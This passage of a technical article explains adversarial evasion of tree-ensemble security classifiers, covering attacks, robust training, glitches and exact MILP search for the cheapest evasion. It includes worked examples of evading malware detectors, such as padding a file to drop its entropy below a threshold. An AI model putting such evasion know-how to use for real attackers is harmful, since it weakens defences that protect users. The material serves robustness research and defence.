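# Cost-aware adversarial robustness of tree ensembles in security classifiers

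## What are tree ensembles, and what does it mean to evade one?

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Security teams use the two common kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, to detect malware, spam, phishing and network intrusions. Attackers respond by changing their files, messages and web addresses until something evades the detector. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still classifies correctly after such changes. Some changes cost an attacker almost nothing, while others cost money or break the attack. Researchers on cost-aware robustness try to train classifiers that attackers can evade only with expensive changes.

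### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree takes a list of numbers, called features, as input and puts it through a series of comparisons. Each internal node holds one comparison, or split, of the form x_j < η, where x_j is the value of feature j and η is a threshold. The input goes to the left child if the comparison is true and to the right child otherwise. When it reaches a leaf, the tree outputs the number stored there.

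Suppose a malware detector is a decision tree with two features: the entropy of a file's bytes (from 0 to 8 bits per byte, with compressed or encrypted content near 8) and the number of certificates in its digital signature. The root split is "entropy < 7.2". Files below the threshold go straight to a leaf with a malice score of 0.1. The others reach a second split, "certificates < 1", which sends unsigned files to a leaf with score 0.9 and signed files to a leaf with score 0.3. The detector flags files that score at least 0.5, so it flags an unsigned file with entropy 7.6. The file's author can append plain text to the end, which Windows ignores when loading the program, until the entropy falls to 7.1 and the score to 0.1. The score stays at 0.9 until the entropy drops below 7.2, because a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold.

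One small tree makes a poor detector, so practitioners combine many. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, write the prediction of an ensemble of K trees f_1, ..., f_K as

ŷ = a · (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + ... + f_K(x)),

with a = 1/K for a random forest and a = 1 for gradient-boosted trees. In a random forest each tree grows from its own random sample of the training data, and at every node the training algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The trees do not depend on one another and can grow in parallel. Averaging them reduces overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit accidents of its training data. Gradient boosting grows the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used software libraries for it. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe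 a further step called shrinkage: the algorithm multiplies each new tree by a small factor, which leaves room for later trees to improve the result.

### How ordinary training picks a split

The number of possible trees is far too large to search, so training is greedy. At each node, the algorithm computes how much each combination of feature and candidate threshold would improve some score, and keeps the best split. It then does the same at the two children, and stops when the score no longer improves or the tree reaches a set depth. The improvement from a split, called its gain, is the score of I minus the combined score of I_L and I_R, where I is the set of training inputs at the node, and I_L and I_R are the parts that the split sends left and right.

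A common score for random forests is the Gini impurity,

Gini(I) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²,

where p_k is the share of class k among the inputs in I. It is 0 when all inputs belong to one class and 0.5 when two classes are equally common. The impurity after a split is the average over the two children, weighted by their sizes:

Gini(I_L, I_R) = (|I_L| / |I|) · Gini(I_L) + (|I_R| / |I|) · Gini(I_R).

Suppose six files reach a node, four malicious and two benign. The impurity is 1 − (4/6)² − (2/6)² ≈ 0.444. A split that separates the classes perfectly leaves an impurity of 0, for a gain of 0.444. Another split might put two malicious files on one side and the remaining two malicious and two benign files on the other. The first side has impurity 0 and the second has impurity 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.333, so the gain is 0.111.

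XGBoost uses a score that works for any loss function with first and second derivatives. For training input i, let g_i be the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction and h_i the second. Let G_L and H_L be the sums of g_i and h_i over the left child, and G_R and H_R the sums over the right. In this notation Chen and Guestrin's gain is

Gain = ½ · [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ.

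The constant λ penalises large leaf values, and γ is a fixed penalty for each additional leaf, so a split is worthwhile only if it lowers the rest of the objective by more than γ. A leaf with sums G and H outputs −G / (H + λ).

We can calculate the gain for the same six files. With the usual logistic loss, g_i is p minus the true label and h_i is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that file i is malicious. Before the first tree, every file has p = 0.5, so each malicious file contributes g = −0.5, each benign file contributes g = 0.5, and both kinds contribute h = 0.25. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the perfect split has a gain of ½ · (4/2 + 1/1.5 − 1/2.5) ≈ 1.13, and the other split has a gain of about 0.13. The leaf with the four malicious files outputs +1, and the leaf with the two benign files outputs about −0.67.

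Both formulas give the perfect split the highest score, and neither has a term for the distance between the files and the threshold η. The gain is the same whether the malicious files lie far from η or so close that a tiny change would move them across it.

### Why security teams use them

Detectors in security often work on tabular data, meaning a fixed row of measurements for each file, web address or network connection. Chen and colleagues list published uses of tree ensembles against malware distribution, phishing emails, social engineering and online scams. According to *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025), tree ensembles train and predict quickly without graphics processors, are easy to tune, and are simpler to interpret than neural networks of similar accuracy. Their lead on tabular data in general has narrowed. In *TabArena* (2025), a continuously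 updated benchmark, boosted trees are still among the strong contenders, but deep learning has caught up when the time budget allows combining several tuned networks, and pretrained "foundation" models do better on small datasets.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison for Windows malware. It trained 30 detectors on the same files and scored each from 0 to 1 on detection, detection of files from later years, resistance to attack, and speed. Gradient-boosted trees had the highest average, 0.86, just ahead of a neural network that reads raw bytes, at 0.85. The gap was wider on later files, where the trees scored 0.78 and no other model scored more than 0.70. However, the boosted model was the only one of the 30 that used hand-designed features, so the comparison cannot show whether the trees or the features explain its lead. Ponte and colleagues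 credit the features.

Those features come from EMBER, a series of public malware datasets. The newest, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), contains more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Each file becomes a vector of 2,568 numbers, which include its size and entropy, counts of revealing strings, fields from its headers and details of its signature. Joyce, Zak and colleagues trained a LightGBM model with 500 boosting rounds and 64 leaves per tree on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The FPR is the share of benign inputs that a detector flags as malicious, so the model raised about 3,000 false alarms on the 303,000 benign files in the test set.

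Many users need a much lower FPR, below 0.1% according to Joyce and colleagues. Detection falls as the allowed FPR falls, so a detection rate means very little without its FPR. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), a LightGBM model with 384 features caught 97.50% of malware at 1% FPR and 91.25% at 0.1%.

Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected at first. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware. Part of the drop occurred because this measure falls when malware is rarer among the test files. Rarity cannot explain all of it, because the model scored 0.8992 when they mixed the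 same benign files with even fewer malicious ones, 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. The model therefore did badly on challenge files that nobody had designed to evade it.

### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it benign. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for a tree ensemble includes every threshold and leaf value. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and read the resulting labels or scores. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the features but not the trained model. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box analysis as the way to test a defence against the worst case. The attacks in EXE-Bench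 were black-box, with at most 500 queries per file, so the boosted trees' robustness score of 0.80 there does not show how they would perform against a white-box attacker.

To compare evasions one needs a measure of how much the attacker changed. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, define the optimal evasion of a classifier c at an input x as the solution x′ of

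minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x) ≠ c(x′),

where d is the chosen distance. The smallest value of d is the minimal evasion distance of that input. They work with four distances, and the choice among them affects what the best evasion looks like. The third column of the table gives the size of a change that raises one feature by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone.

| Distance | Definition | Size of the example | Kind of change it favours |
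|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | very few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 | few features, by limited amounts |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 5 | small changes to more features |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | the smallest possible changes, spread evenly |

Much of the work on robust trees limits the attacker with an L-infinity bound of size ε, which allows every feature to change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. A correctly classified input stays correctly classified under all such changes exactly when its minimal evasion distance, also measured in L-infinity, is larger than ε. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, since the attacker may also leave the input alone.

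Neither number is enough to evaluate a security classifier. A detector that flags everything is impossible to evade, but its false positive rate (FPR) is 100%. Developers of benign software have no reason to make it look malicious, so in practice only malicious inputs are altered, and it makes sense to measure the FPR on unaltered benign inputs.

### Feature space and problem space

All these distances apply to vectors of numbers, but an attacker has to produce a real program, email or stream of traffic. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). For software, φ generally can't be inverted, so an attacker who has found an evasive vector may not know which program, if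 any, would produce it.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that a real attack has to meet:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code to a program but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: the object must still do its job. For malware that means the malicious function still works, which the attacker can check with tests.
- Plausibility: the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
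- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, for instance a tool that strips out dead code.

Meeting the constraints usually changes other features. To add one system call to a program, the attacker may have to add valid parameters and import the library the call depends on, and each addition can raise or lower the malice score. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features changed in this way side-effect features.

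They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if there is a feature-space attack within the feature changes that the real constraints imply. A proof of robustness in feature space therefore carries over to real files, provided that the allowed changes cover everything a real attacker could do. A feature-space attack does not guarantee a problem-space attack, because an evasive vector may correspond to no working program. But producing a working program that evades the classifier is not always hard. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign apps into malicious ones and evaded the malware classifier DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The experiment shows that attackers can produce real apps that evade a classifier, but it does not measure the robustness of trees, because both targets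 are linear models.

### One limit for every feature

The value of a feature-space guarantee therefore depends on whether the allowed changes resemble what attackers can do, and an L-infinity bound matches this poorly for security features. Even if each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every feature by up to a tenth of its range, however difficult or expensive that shift would be. The problem is worse for yes-or-no features, where any change has size 1. A bound below 1 forbids all changes to these features, and a bound of 1 lets the attacker change all of them at once.

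Chen and colleagues point out that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than he can rent new servers. The direction of a change also matters, since removing a signature from malware is much easier than adding one from Microsoft. Their example has four training points and two features. If the attacker can move both features equally far in either direction, the best split classifies three of the four points correctly and seems to keep that 75% accuracy under attack. Their more realistic attacker can raise the first feature further than he can lower it and can hardly move the second. Against him, the same split classifies only half the points correctly, while a split chosen for his ranges classifies all four correctly, with or without an attack. The example is constructed, so its percentages don't measure any real detector's accuracy.

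In Chen, Wang and colleagues' work on Twitter spam, for example, one feature counts the domains that share an IP address with the page where a spam link finally lands. Their conference slides list this number as cheap to increase, because the spammer can point another domain at a server he already has, and expensive to decrease, because he must pay for new hosting to spread his domains out. No single limit on the change suits both directions. If the limit is wide enough to cover the cheap increases, training also guards against decreases that few spammers would pay for, which can reduce accuracy. Tightening it to suit the decreases leaves the classifier open to larger increases.

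## How do adversarial examples against trees differ from those against neural networks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Most methods for finding such inputs come from work on neural networks, whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change. A tree ensemble's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Many standard attacks therefore fail against trees, even trees that are easy to evade by other means.

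### Boxes and jumps

The example detector in the previous section has one threshold on entropy, at 7.2, and one on the number of certificates, at 1. These thresholds divide the possible files into regions, and all files in a region get the same score. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) calls the region of inputs that reach one leaf a bounding box. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and each limit is either a threshold on the path to the leaf or infinite.

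An input reaches one leaf in each of the K trees. The inputs that reach the same K leaves also form a box, the intersection of the K bounding boxes:

B = [l_1, r_1) × [l_2, r_2) × ... × [l_d, r_d),

where d is the number of features, and l_j and r_j are the limits for feature j. The ensemble's output is constant throughout B.

Attacks on neural networks usually rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

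x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss at the input x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient after each. For a tree ensemble the gradient is zero inside every box and doesn't exist at the thresholds, so it is zero almost everywhere.

Small changes to many features also add up differently. Suppose a neural network's score has a slope of 0.02 or −0.02 in each of 1,000 features. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 in the right direction changes the score by about 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2. The same 1,000 moves leave a tree ensemble's score unchanged if none of them crosses a threshold.

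### A zero gradient does not mean robustness

FGSM would fail against a boosted tree model because the model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which gives the attack no direction to move in. Moving one feature across a single threshold might still cause an error. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) demonstrated this weakness with attacks that need no gradient and found that tree models, like neural networks, are easy to compromise.

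*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto et al., 2025) compared tree ensembles and neural networks on a phishing dataset with 63 features. Its strongest attack takes gradient steps if the model is differentiable, then runs an evolutionary search that keeps and recombines the most promising altered inputs. Accuracy on the attacked class fell from 97.4% to 16.3% for XGBoost and from 95.9% to 48.3% for a random forest. Five neural networks ended between 8.3% and 56.9%, so neither kind of model was clearly safer.

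A white-box attacker can also restore a useful gradient. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) replaces the trees with a smoothed version and follows its gradient. The direct calculation takes a lot of compute because it has to include every possible path through every tree.

Black-box attackers often estimate gradients from queries. The ZOO attack changes one feature at a time by a small amount δ and computes

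g_j = (L(x + δe_j) − L(x)) / δ,

where L is the loss and e_j is the vector with a 1 for feature j and 0 elsewhere. Consider an unsigned file with entropy 7.6 in the example detector. If δ is 0.01, the detector gives a score of 0.9 both before and after the change, so the estimated gradient for entropy is 0. The attacker learns nothing about the threshold at 7.2.

### ZOO, Square and HopSkipJump on security data

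In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured how misleading this failure can be. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four datasets: one of phishing pages, the network intrusion datasets UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT, and HIKARI-2021, which contains encrypted traffic. They rescaled each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change every feature by up to ε, for ε from 0 to 0.30.

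The three black-box attacks were ZOO, Square and HopSkipJump. ZOO estimates the gradient and follows it. Square tries random changes within the L-infinity bound and keeps those that increase the loss. HopSkipJump uses only predicted labels. It alternates between running a binary search for the boundary between the classes and using random samples to estimate the best direction along that boundary.

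Their Robustness Index averages accuracy under attack over all the perturbation sizes:

RI = (1 / ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_max.

If an attack never fools a model, the model's index equals its ordinary accuracy. Square produced the lowest index in all eight cases, so it was the strongest attack.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump |
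|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
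| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost appears almost perfectly robust and safer than the random forest when tested with ZOO alone, but the ranking reverses under Square.

The difference in query budgets cannot explain ZOO's failure. ZOO made 20(d + 1) queries at each perturbation size, or 980 on the phishing data, while Square made 150. When Rajhans and Khawarev gave ZOO more queries and more steps, XGBoost's index on the phishing data did not change and the forest's fell slightly. On UNSW-NB15, probing all the features instead of about an eighth of them lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square. Neither test varied the probe length δ, and a longer probe would cross more thresholds.

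It is less clear why ZOO does better against random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev credit averaging, which they say makes the forest's boundaries smoother. But a forest's output is still constant inside boxes, and their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, with up to 12 levels against 6 on the phishing data. Deeper trees can have more thresholds for a probe to cross, and the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of averaging. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features, because the forest's index was 0.679 on the 10-feature dataset, but it was lower, at 0.654, on the 83-feature dataset.

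The study also measured changes in SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its features and which security analysts often use to understand an alert. ZOO substantially changed XGBoost's SHAP values even where it hardly changed any labels. For trees, these values depend on the input only through the comparisons at the splits, so they too are constant inside a box. ZOO must therefore have moved inputs across thresholds, but the combined effect of these moves did not change the label. Square also makes random changes, but it keeps only those that help.

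Rajhans and Khawarev then used Square with ε = 0.3 to create altered training examples, added them to the original training set in a number equal to 25% of its size, and retrained the models. XGBoost's index under Square on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001. (The starting value differs slightly from the one in the table.) The random forest's index on the same data fell slightly, from 0.769 to 0.720. They suspect that ε = 0.3 was too large for a model that was already moderately robust.

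On UNSW-NB15, the forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340, but at ε = 0.3 it still classified only 7% of the attacked inputs correctly. On the same dataset, XGBoost gained 0.075 under Square, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The retraining did not use ZOO or HopSkipJump, so the gains under those attacks suggest that the model learned more than how to recognise Square's changes.

The figures in the table come from single runs, on 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square and 120 for HopSkipJump. The main finding held across five random seeds. The average gap between XGBoost's indices under ZOO and Square ranged from 0.534 to 0.575 across the datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035 on each.

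The absolute values are harder to interpret because two errors bias them in opposite directions. Rajhans and Khawarev ran no exact attack, so inputs that survived Square may still have had an evasion within the bound, which makes the models look too robust. The attacks also changed each feature independently, which makes the models look too weak because it could produce traffic records with byte and packet counts that no real connection could have.

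The phishing data have a similar problem. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the features as binary or ternary. A yes-or-no feature, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 0.3 standard deviations moves it by at most 0.15, to a value no real page can have. Whether the change affects the label depends on where training happened to put the threshold between 0 and 1. Some of XGBoost's apparent weakness on phishing may come from such impossible inputs.

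The error from weak attacks can be large. Zhang and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with an exact solver on a boosted model for web spam. HopSkipJump's evasions had an average L-infinity size of 0.023, about 29 times the true minimum of 0.0008. On a model trained for robustness, the averages were 0.043 for HopSkipJump and 0.015 for the exact solver. Robust training therefore increased the true minimum almost 19-fold, but HopSkipJump's estimate less than doubled. A weak attack can thus understate the benefit of a defence as well as overstate the robustness of a model.

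### One small step can change many trees

Most small changes to an input don't affect a tree ensemble's output, but even a tiny change can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. Trees in an ensemble often share thresholds, especially when a feature takes only a few distinct values. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their attack because crossing a shared threshold changed an input's leaf in several trees at once.

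Suppose ten trees in a boosted malware detector split on entropy at 7.2, and each adds 0.2 less to a certain file's score if the file's entropy is below that threshold. Reducing the entropy from 7.201 to 7.199 then lowers the score by 2. If the score was +1, it becomes −1, and the predicted probability of malware falls from 73% to 27%. A neural network can also be very sensitive to small changes, but the output of an ordinary feed-forward network is continuous, so the effect of a change shrinks toward zero as the change does.

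The output can also jump back. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch through three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in a single feature i, with x in the middle. The output at x must be either lower than at both neighbours or higher than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺_i − x⁻_i),

so it is large when the output swings a long way within a short distance.

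In a breast cancer model trained with XGBoost, one feature measures concave points in the outlines of cells, and a higher value usually indicates a greater likelihood of cancer. With all other features fixed, the model's output was 0.80 when this feature was 0.0507, dropped to 0.29 at 0.0526 and rose to 0.71 at 0.0539. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. In a malware detector, a similar glitch could let an attacker evade detection by making a file look slightly more suspicious.

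A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. Chandra and colleagues state that these must belong to different trees, but they show only that there are two thresholds. A single tree that splits twice on one feature can output 1, then 0, then 1 as the feature's value rises.

An exact search found at least one feature with a glitch in each of 15 benchmark models. In an ordinary model for web spam, 98 of 99 features had a glitch of magnitude at least 0.001. Many of these glitches may lie where no real inputs occur. A search only near thousands of test inputs found 72 glitches in the ordinary web spam model and none in a version trained for robustness. A search of the whole input space still found glitches in 68 of the robust version's 76 features. Robust training appears to have removed the glitches near real inputs but not those elsewhere.

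### Features without splits, and changes that buy nothing

If no tree splits on a feature, every box extends from minus infinity to infinity in that direction, and an attacker gains nothing by changing the feature. Defenders can therefore prevent attacks through a feature by leaving it out of training. In a neural network, every feature connected to the output by non-zero weights can influence the prediction.

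Even when the trees use a feature, many changes to it don't affect the score. Suppose a Twitter spam detector splits on the number of domains that share an IP address, with a threshold at 8, and a spammer's page shares its address with 12. If he pays for enough new hosting to reduce the number to 9, his score stays the same. Reducing it to 7 may change the score, but any further reduction is wasted unless it crosses another threshold. The cheapest evasion therefore leaves each feature either at its original value or just past a threshold.

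This turns the search for the cheapest evasion into a choice among boxes. The distance from an input x to a box is easy to calculate one feature at a time. For feature j it is

- 0 if x_j lies between l_j and r_j,
- l_j − x_j if x_j is too low,
- x_j − r_j if x_j is too high, plus an arbitrarily small amount to get past the threshold.

These numbers give the L1 or L-infinity distance to the box directly. An attacker who could list all the benign-labeled boxes would only need to pick the nearest one.

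The list of boxes is finite, so an exact answer is possible in principle, but the list can be extremely long. A feature with ten distinct thresholds has 11 intervals, and 50 such features give up to 11^50, or about 10^52, boxes. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid listing them by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete for general ensembles, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Exact search also exists for some neural networks, but the problem is simpler to write down for trees because their output is constant inside each box.

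### Do adversarial examples transfer between trees and networks?

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient for a tree ensemble can instead train a neural network on similar data, use its gradient to find adversarial examples, and try them on the trees. This works to the extent that examples made for one model also fool another, a property called transferability.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used images of handwritten digits to test whether adversarial examples made for one model also cause errors in others. Among their models, which included a neural network, logistic regression and a single decision tree, the tree was the most vulnerable to examples made for other models. It misclassified 47% to 89% of them, compared with 1% to 38% for the neural network.

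The comparison was not quite even, because the tree attack had no setting for making larger changes. Its examples had an average L1 change of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the examples made for the neural network. An example that stops just past one tree's threshold is unlikely to change another model's prediction. The experiment is also weak evidence about ensembles, because a single tree can change its label when an input crosses one threshold.

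*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a random forest with 100 trees on loan data. Among inputs on which the forest and a neural network had agreed, 86.1% of the adversarial examples made for the network also fooled the forest.

The most detailed figures for security data come from Djilani and colleagues, who tested every model's adversarial examples on every other model. On the phishing dataset, transfer was common but much weaker than a direct attack. A direct attack reduced XGBoost's accuracy on the attacked class from 97.4% to 16.3%, while examples made for the five neural networks reduced it to 46.6–77.9%. Examples made for XGBoost reduced the networks' accuracy from 92.5–94.4% to 72.8–89.3%.

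Adversarial examples made for TabTransformer, a neural network, transferred better to XGBoost than those made for the random forest, even though XGBoost and the random forest both consist of trees. The TabTransformer examples left XGBoost at 46.6%, while the random forest examples left it at 63.0%. An attacker who suspects that a detector uses trees would therefore not necessarily do best by training trees.

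On their credit dataset, transferred examples even fooled the random forest more often than a direct attack did. The forest classified 27.5% of the attacked inputs correctly when the search targeted the forest itself, but only 6.5% when the examples came from a neural network called VIME. Both attacks had the same limit on the size of the changes, so the direct search had missed many evasions within that limit. An evaluator without an exact solver can try examples made for a neural network before believing a high accuracy under direct attack, which takes little extra work.

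## How is the cheapest evasion computed, and when can robustness be proved?

An attack can fail to find an evasion even when one exists. The mixed-integer linear program (MILP) of Kantchelian and colleagues is guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion if there is one. Faster methods either weaken this guarantee or work only on ensembles trained to be easy to check.

### A three-tree example

Suppose a detector adds up three trees with one split each and calls a sample malicious if the sum is positive:

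- Tree 1 outputs −1.0 if feature 1 is below 0.5, and +1.0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 outputs +0.5 if feature 2 is below 0.5, and −0.8 otherwise.
- Tree 3 outputs −0.6 if feature 3 is below 0.5, and +0.7 otherwise.

A malicious sample with feature values (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. To flip tree 1, the attacker must lower feature 1 by 0.2, plus a tiny amount to get below the threshold. Flipping tree 2 means raising feature 2 by 0.3, and flipping tree 3 means lowering feature 3 by 0.1. The score stays positive after one flip, at 0.2 for tree 1 or 0.9 for either of the others, but any two flips make it negative.

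Now suppose lowering feature 1 costs 4 per unit, raising feature 2 costs 1 and lowering feature 3 costs 2. The three flips then cost 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Trees flipped | New score | L1 distance | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.1 | **0.3** | 1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | **0.5** |

Flipping trees 1 and 3 minimizes L1 distance, but with these costs it costs the attacker twice as much as flipping trees 2 and 3. An evaluator who searched by L1 distance and then added up the costs would report double the minimum cost of evasion.

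### The mixed-integer linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues give every threshold in the ensemble a variable p, which is 1 if the altered input x′ lies below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Trees that use the same threshold share its variable. Every leaf gets a variable l, which is 1 if x′ reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. They then add three groups of constraints.

The first group keeps the thresholds consistent. If a feature has thresholds η_1 < η_2 < ... < η_M, then

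p_1 ≤ p_2 ≤ ... ≤ p_M.

For example, a file with entropy below 6.8 must also have entropy below 7.2.

The second group ties the leaves to the thresholds. Take the malware tree from the first section, which splits on "entropy < 7.2" and then on "certificates < 1". Let l_A be the leaf for low entropy, l_B the leaf for unsigned files with high entropy and l_C the leaf for signed ones. The constraints are

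l_A + l_B + l_C = 1, p_entropy = l_A, l_B ≤ p_cert ≤ 1 − l_C.

If the entropy is at least 7.2, then p_entropy and l_A are 0. If the file is also unsigned, p_cert is 1, which forces l_C to be 0 and l_B to be 1. The second split uses inequalities because a file with low entropy never reaches it. Only the p variables have to be declared as whole numbers, since the constraints then force every l to be 0 or 1, and this saves time because the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

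The third group is a single constraint that requires misclassification. For a malicious sample that the detector flags when the score is positive, it is

Σ_i v_i · l_i ≤ 0,

where v_i is the output of leaf i.

The objective is a weighted sum of the p variables plus a constant. Each threshold's weight is the extra cost of crossing it after crossing any nearer ones. If a file has entropy 7.6 and the entropy thresholds are 7.2 and 6.8, crossing the first adds 0.4 to the L1 cost and crossing the second adds another 0.4. For L-infinity, the program instead minimises one extra variable b, which must be at least as large as the change in each feature.

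In the three-tree example the leaf variables drop out, and the whole program is

minimise 0.2 · p_1 + 0.3 · (1 − p_2) + 0.1 · p_3
subject to 0.9 − 2.0 · p_1 + 1.3 · p_2 − 1.3 · p_3 ≤ 0,

with each p equal to 0 or 1. The original sample has p = (0, 1, 0) and a score of 2.2. The cheapest solution is p = (1, 1, 1), which flips trees 1 and 3 at a cost of 0.3.

### Separate weights for raising and lowering a feature

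Chen, Wang and colleagues replace the distance with a total cost that depends on direction. In slightly different notation, it is

cost(x, x′) = Σ_j [ w_j⁺ · max(x′_j − x_j, 0) + w_j⁻ · max(x_j − x′_j, 0) ],

where w_j⁺ is the cost of raising feature j by one unit and w_j⁻ the cost of lowering it by one unit. They match the weights to the costs used in training, so the minimum is the model's adaptive attack cost on that input.

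The MILP needs no new variables for this. An attacker crosses thresholds above the current value only by raising the feature, and thresholds below it only by lowering the feature. Each threshold's weight is therefore multiplied by w_j⁺ or w_j⁻, depending on which side of the sample it lies. In the example, the objective becomes

0.8 · p_1 + 0.3 · (1 − p_2) + 0.2 · p_3,

and the constraint stays the same. The cheapest solution is now p = (0, 0, 1), which flips trees 2 and 3 at a cost of 0.5.

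Each threshold has its own weight, so the unit cost can also vary along a feature's range. For example, the first new server might cost more than the tenth. The total cost must be the sum of the costs for each feature, unless the evaluator adds variables for combinations of features.

The program can also include constraints that link features. Suppose a network detector encodes a connection's protocol as K yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is 1. If p_i is 1 when feature i is off and 0 when it is on, the constraint p_1 + ... + p_K = K − 1 excludes connections with two protocols or none. Kantchelian and colleagues propose such constraints for dependencies that feature extraction creates. These constraints would remove some of the impossible inputs that made the attacks in the previous section hard to interpret.

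### Why an infeasible program is a proof

An evaluator can check whether any evasion exists within given limits by fixing the p variables of all thresholds that the attacker cannot reach. Suppose the attacker in the example can lower feature 1 by at most 0.1, raise feature 2 by at most 0.4 and lower feature 3 by at most 0.05. These changes cannot reach the thresholds on features 1 and 3, so p_1 and p_3 stay at 0. The misclassification constraint becomes 0.9 + 1.3 · p_2 ≤ 0, which neither value of p_2 satisfies, so the program is infeasible.

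Every input within the limits corresponds to a setting of the variables that meets the consistency constraints. If none of these settings also meets the misclassification constraint, no input within the limits evades the detector. Infeasibility therefore proves robustness for that sample, model and set of limits, as does a minimum cost above the attacker's budget.

The proof holds only if the solver finishes its search, and only up to numerical error. Kantchelian and colleagues move features past thresholds by 10⁻⁴, about the size of the solver's tolerance. If the solver stops early, the best evasion it has found gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

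### Why the search can take so long

Kantchelian and colleagues' hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of m clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to find true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

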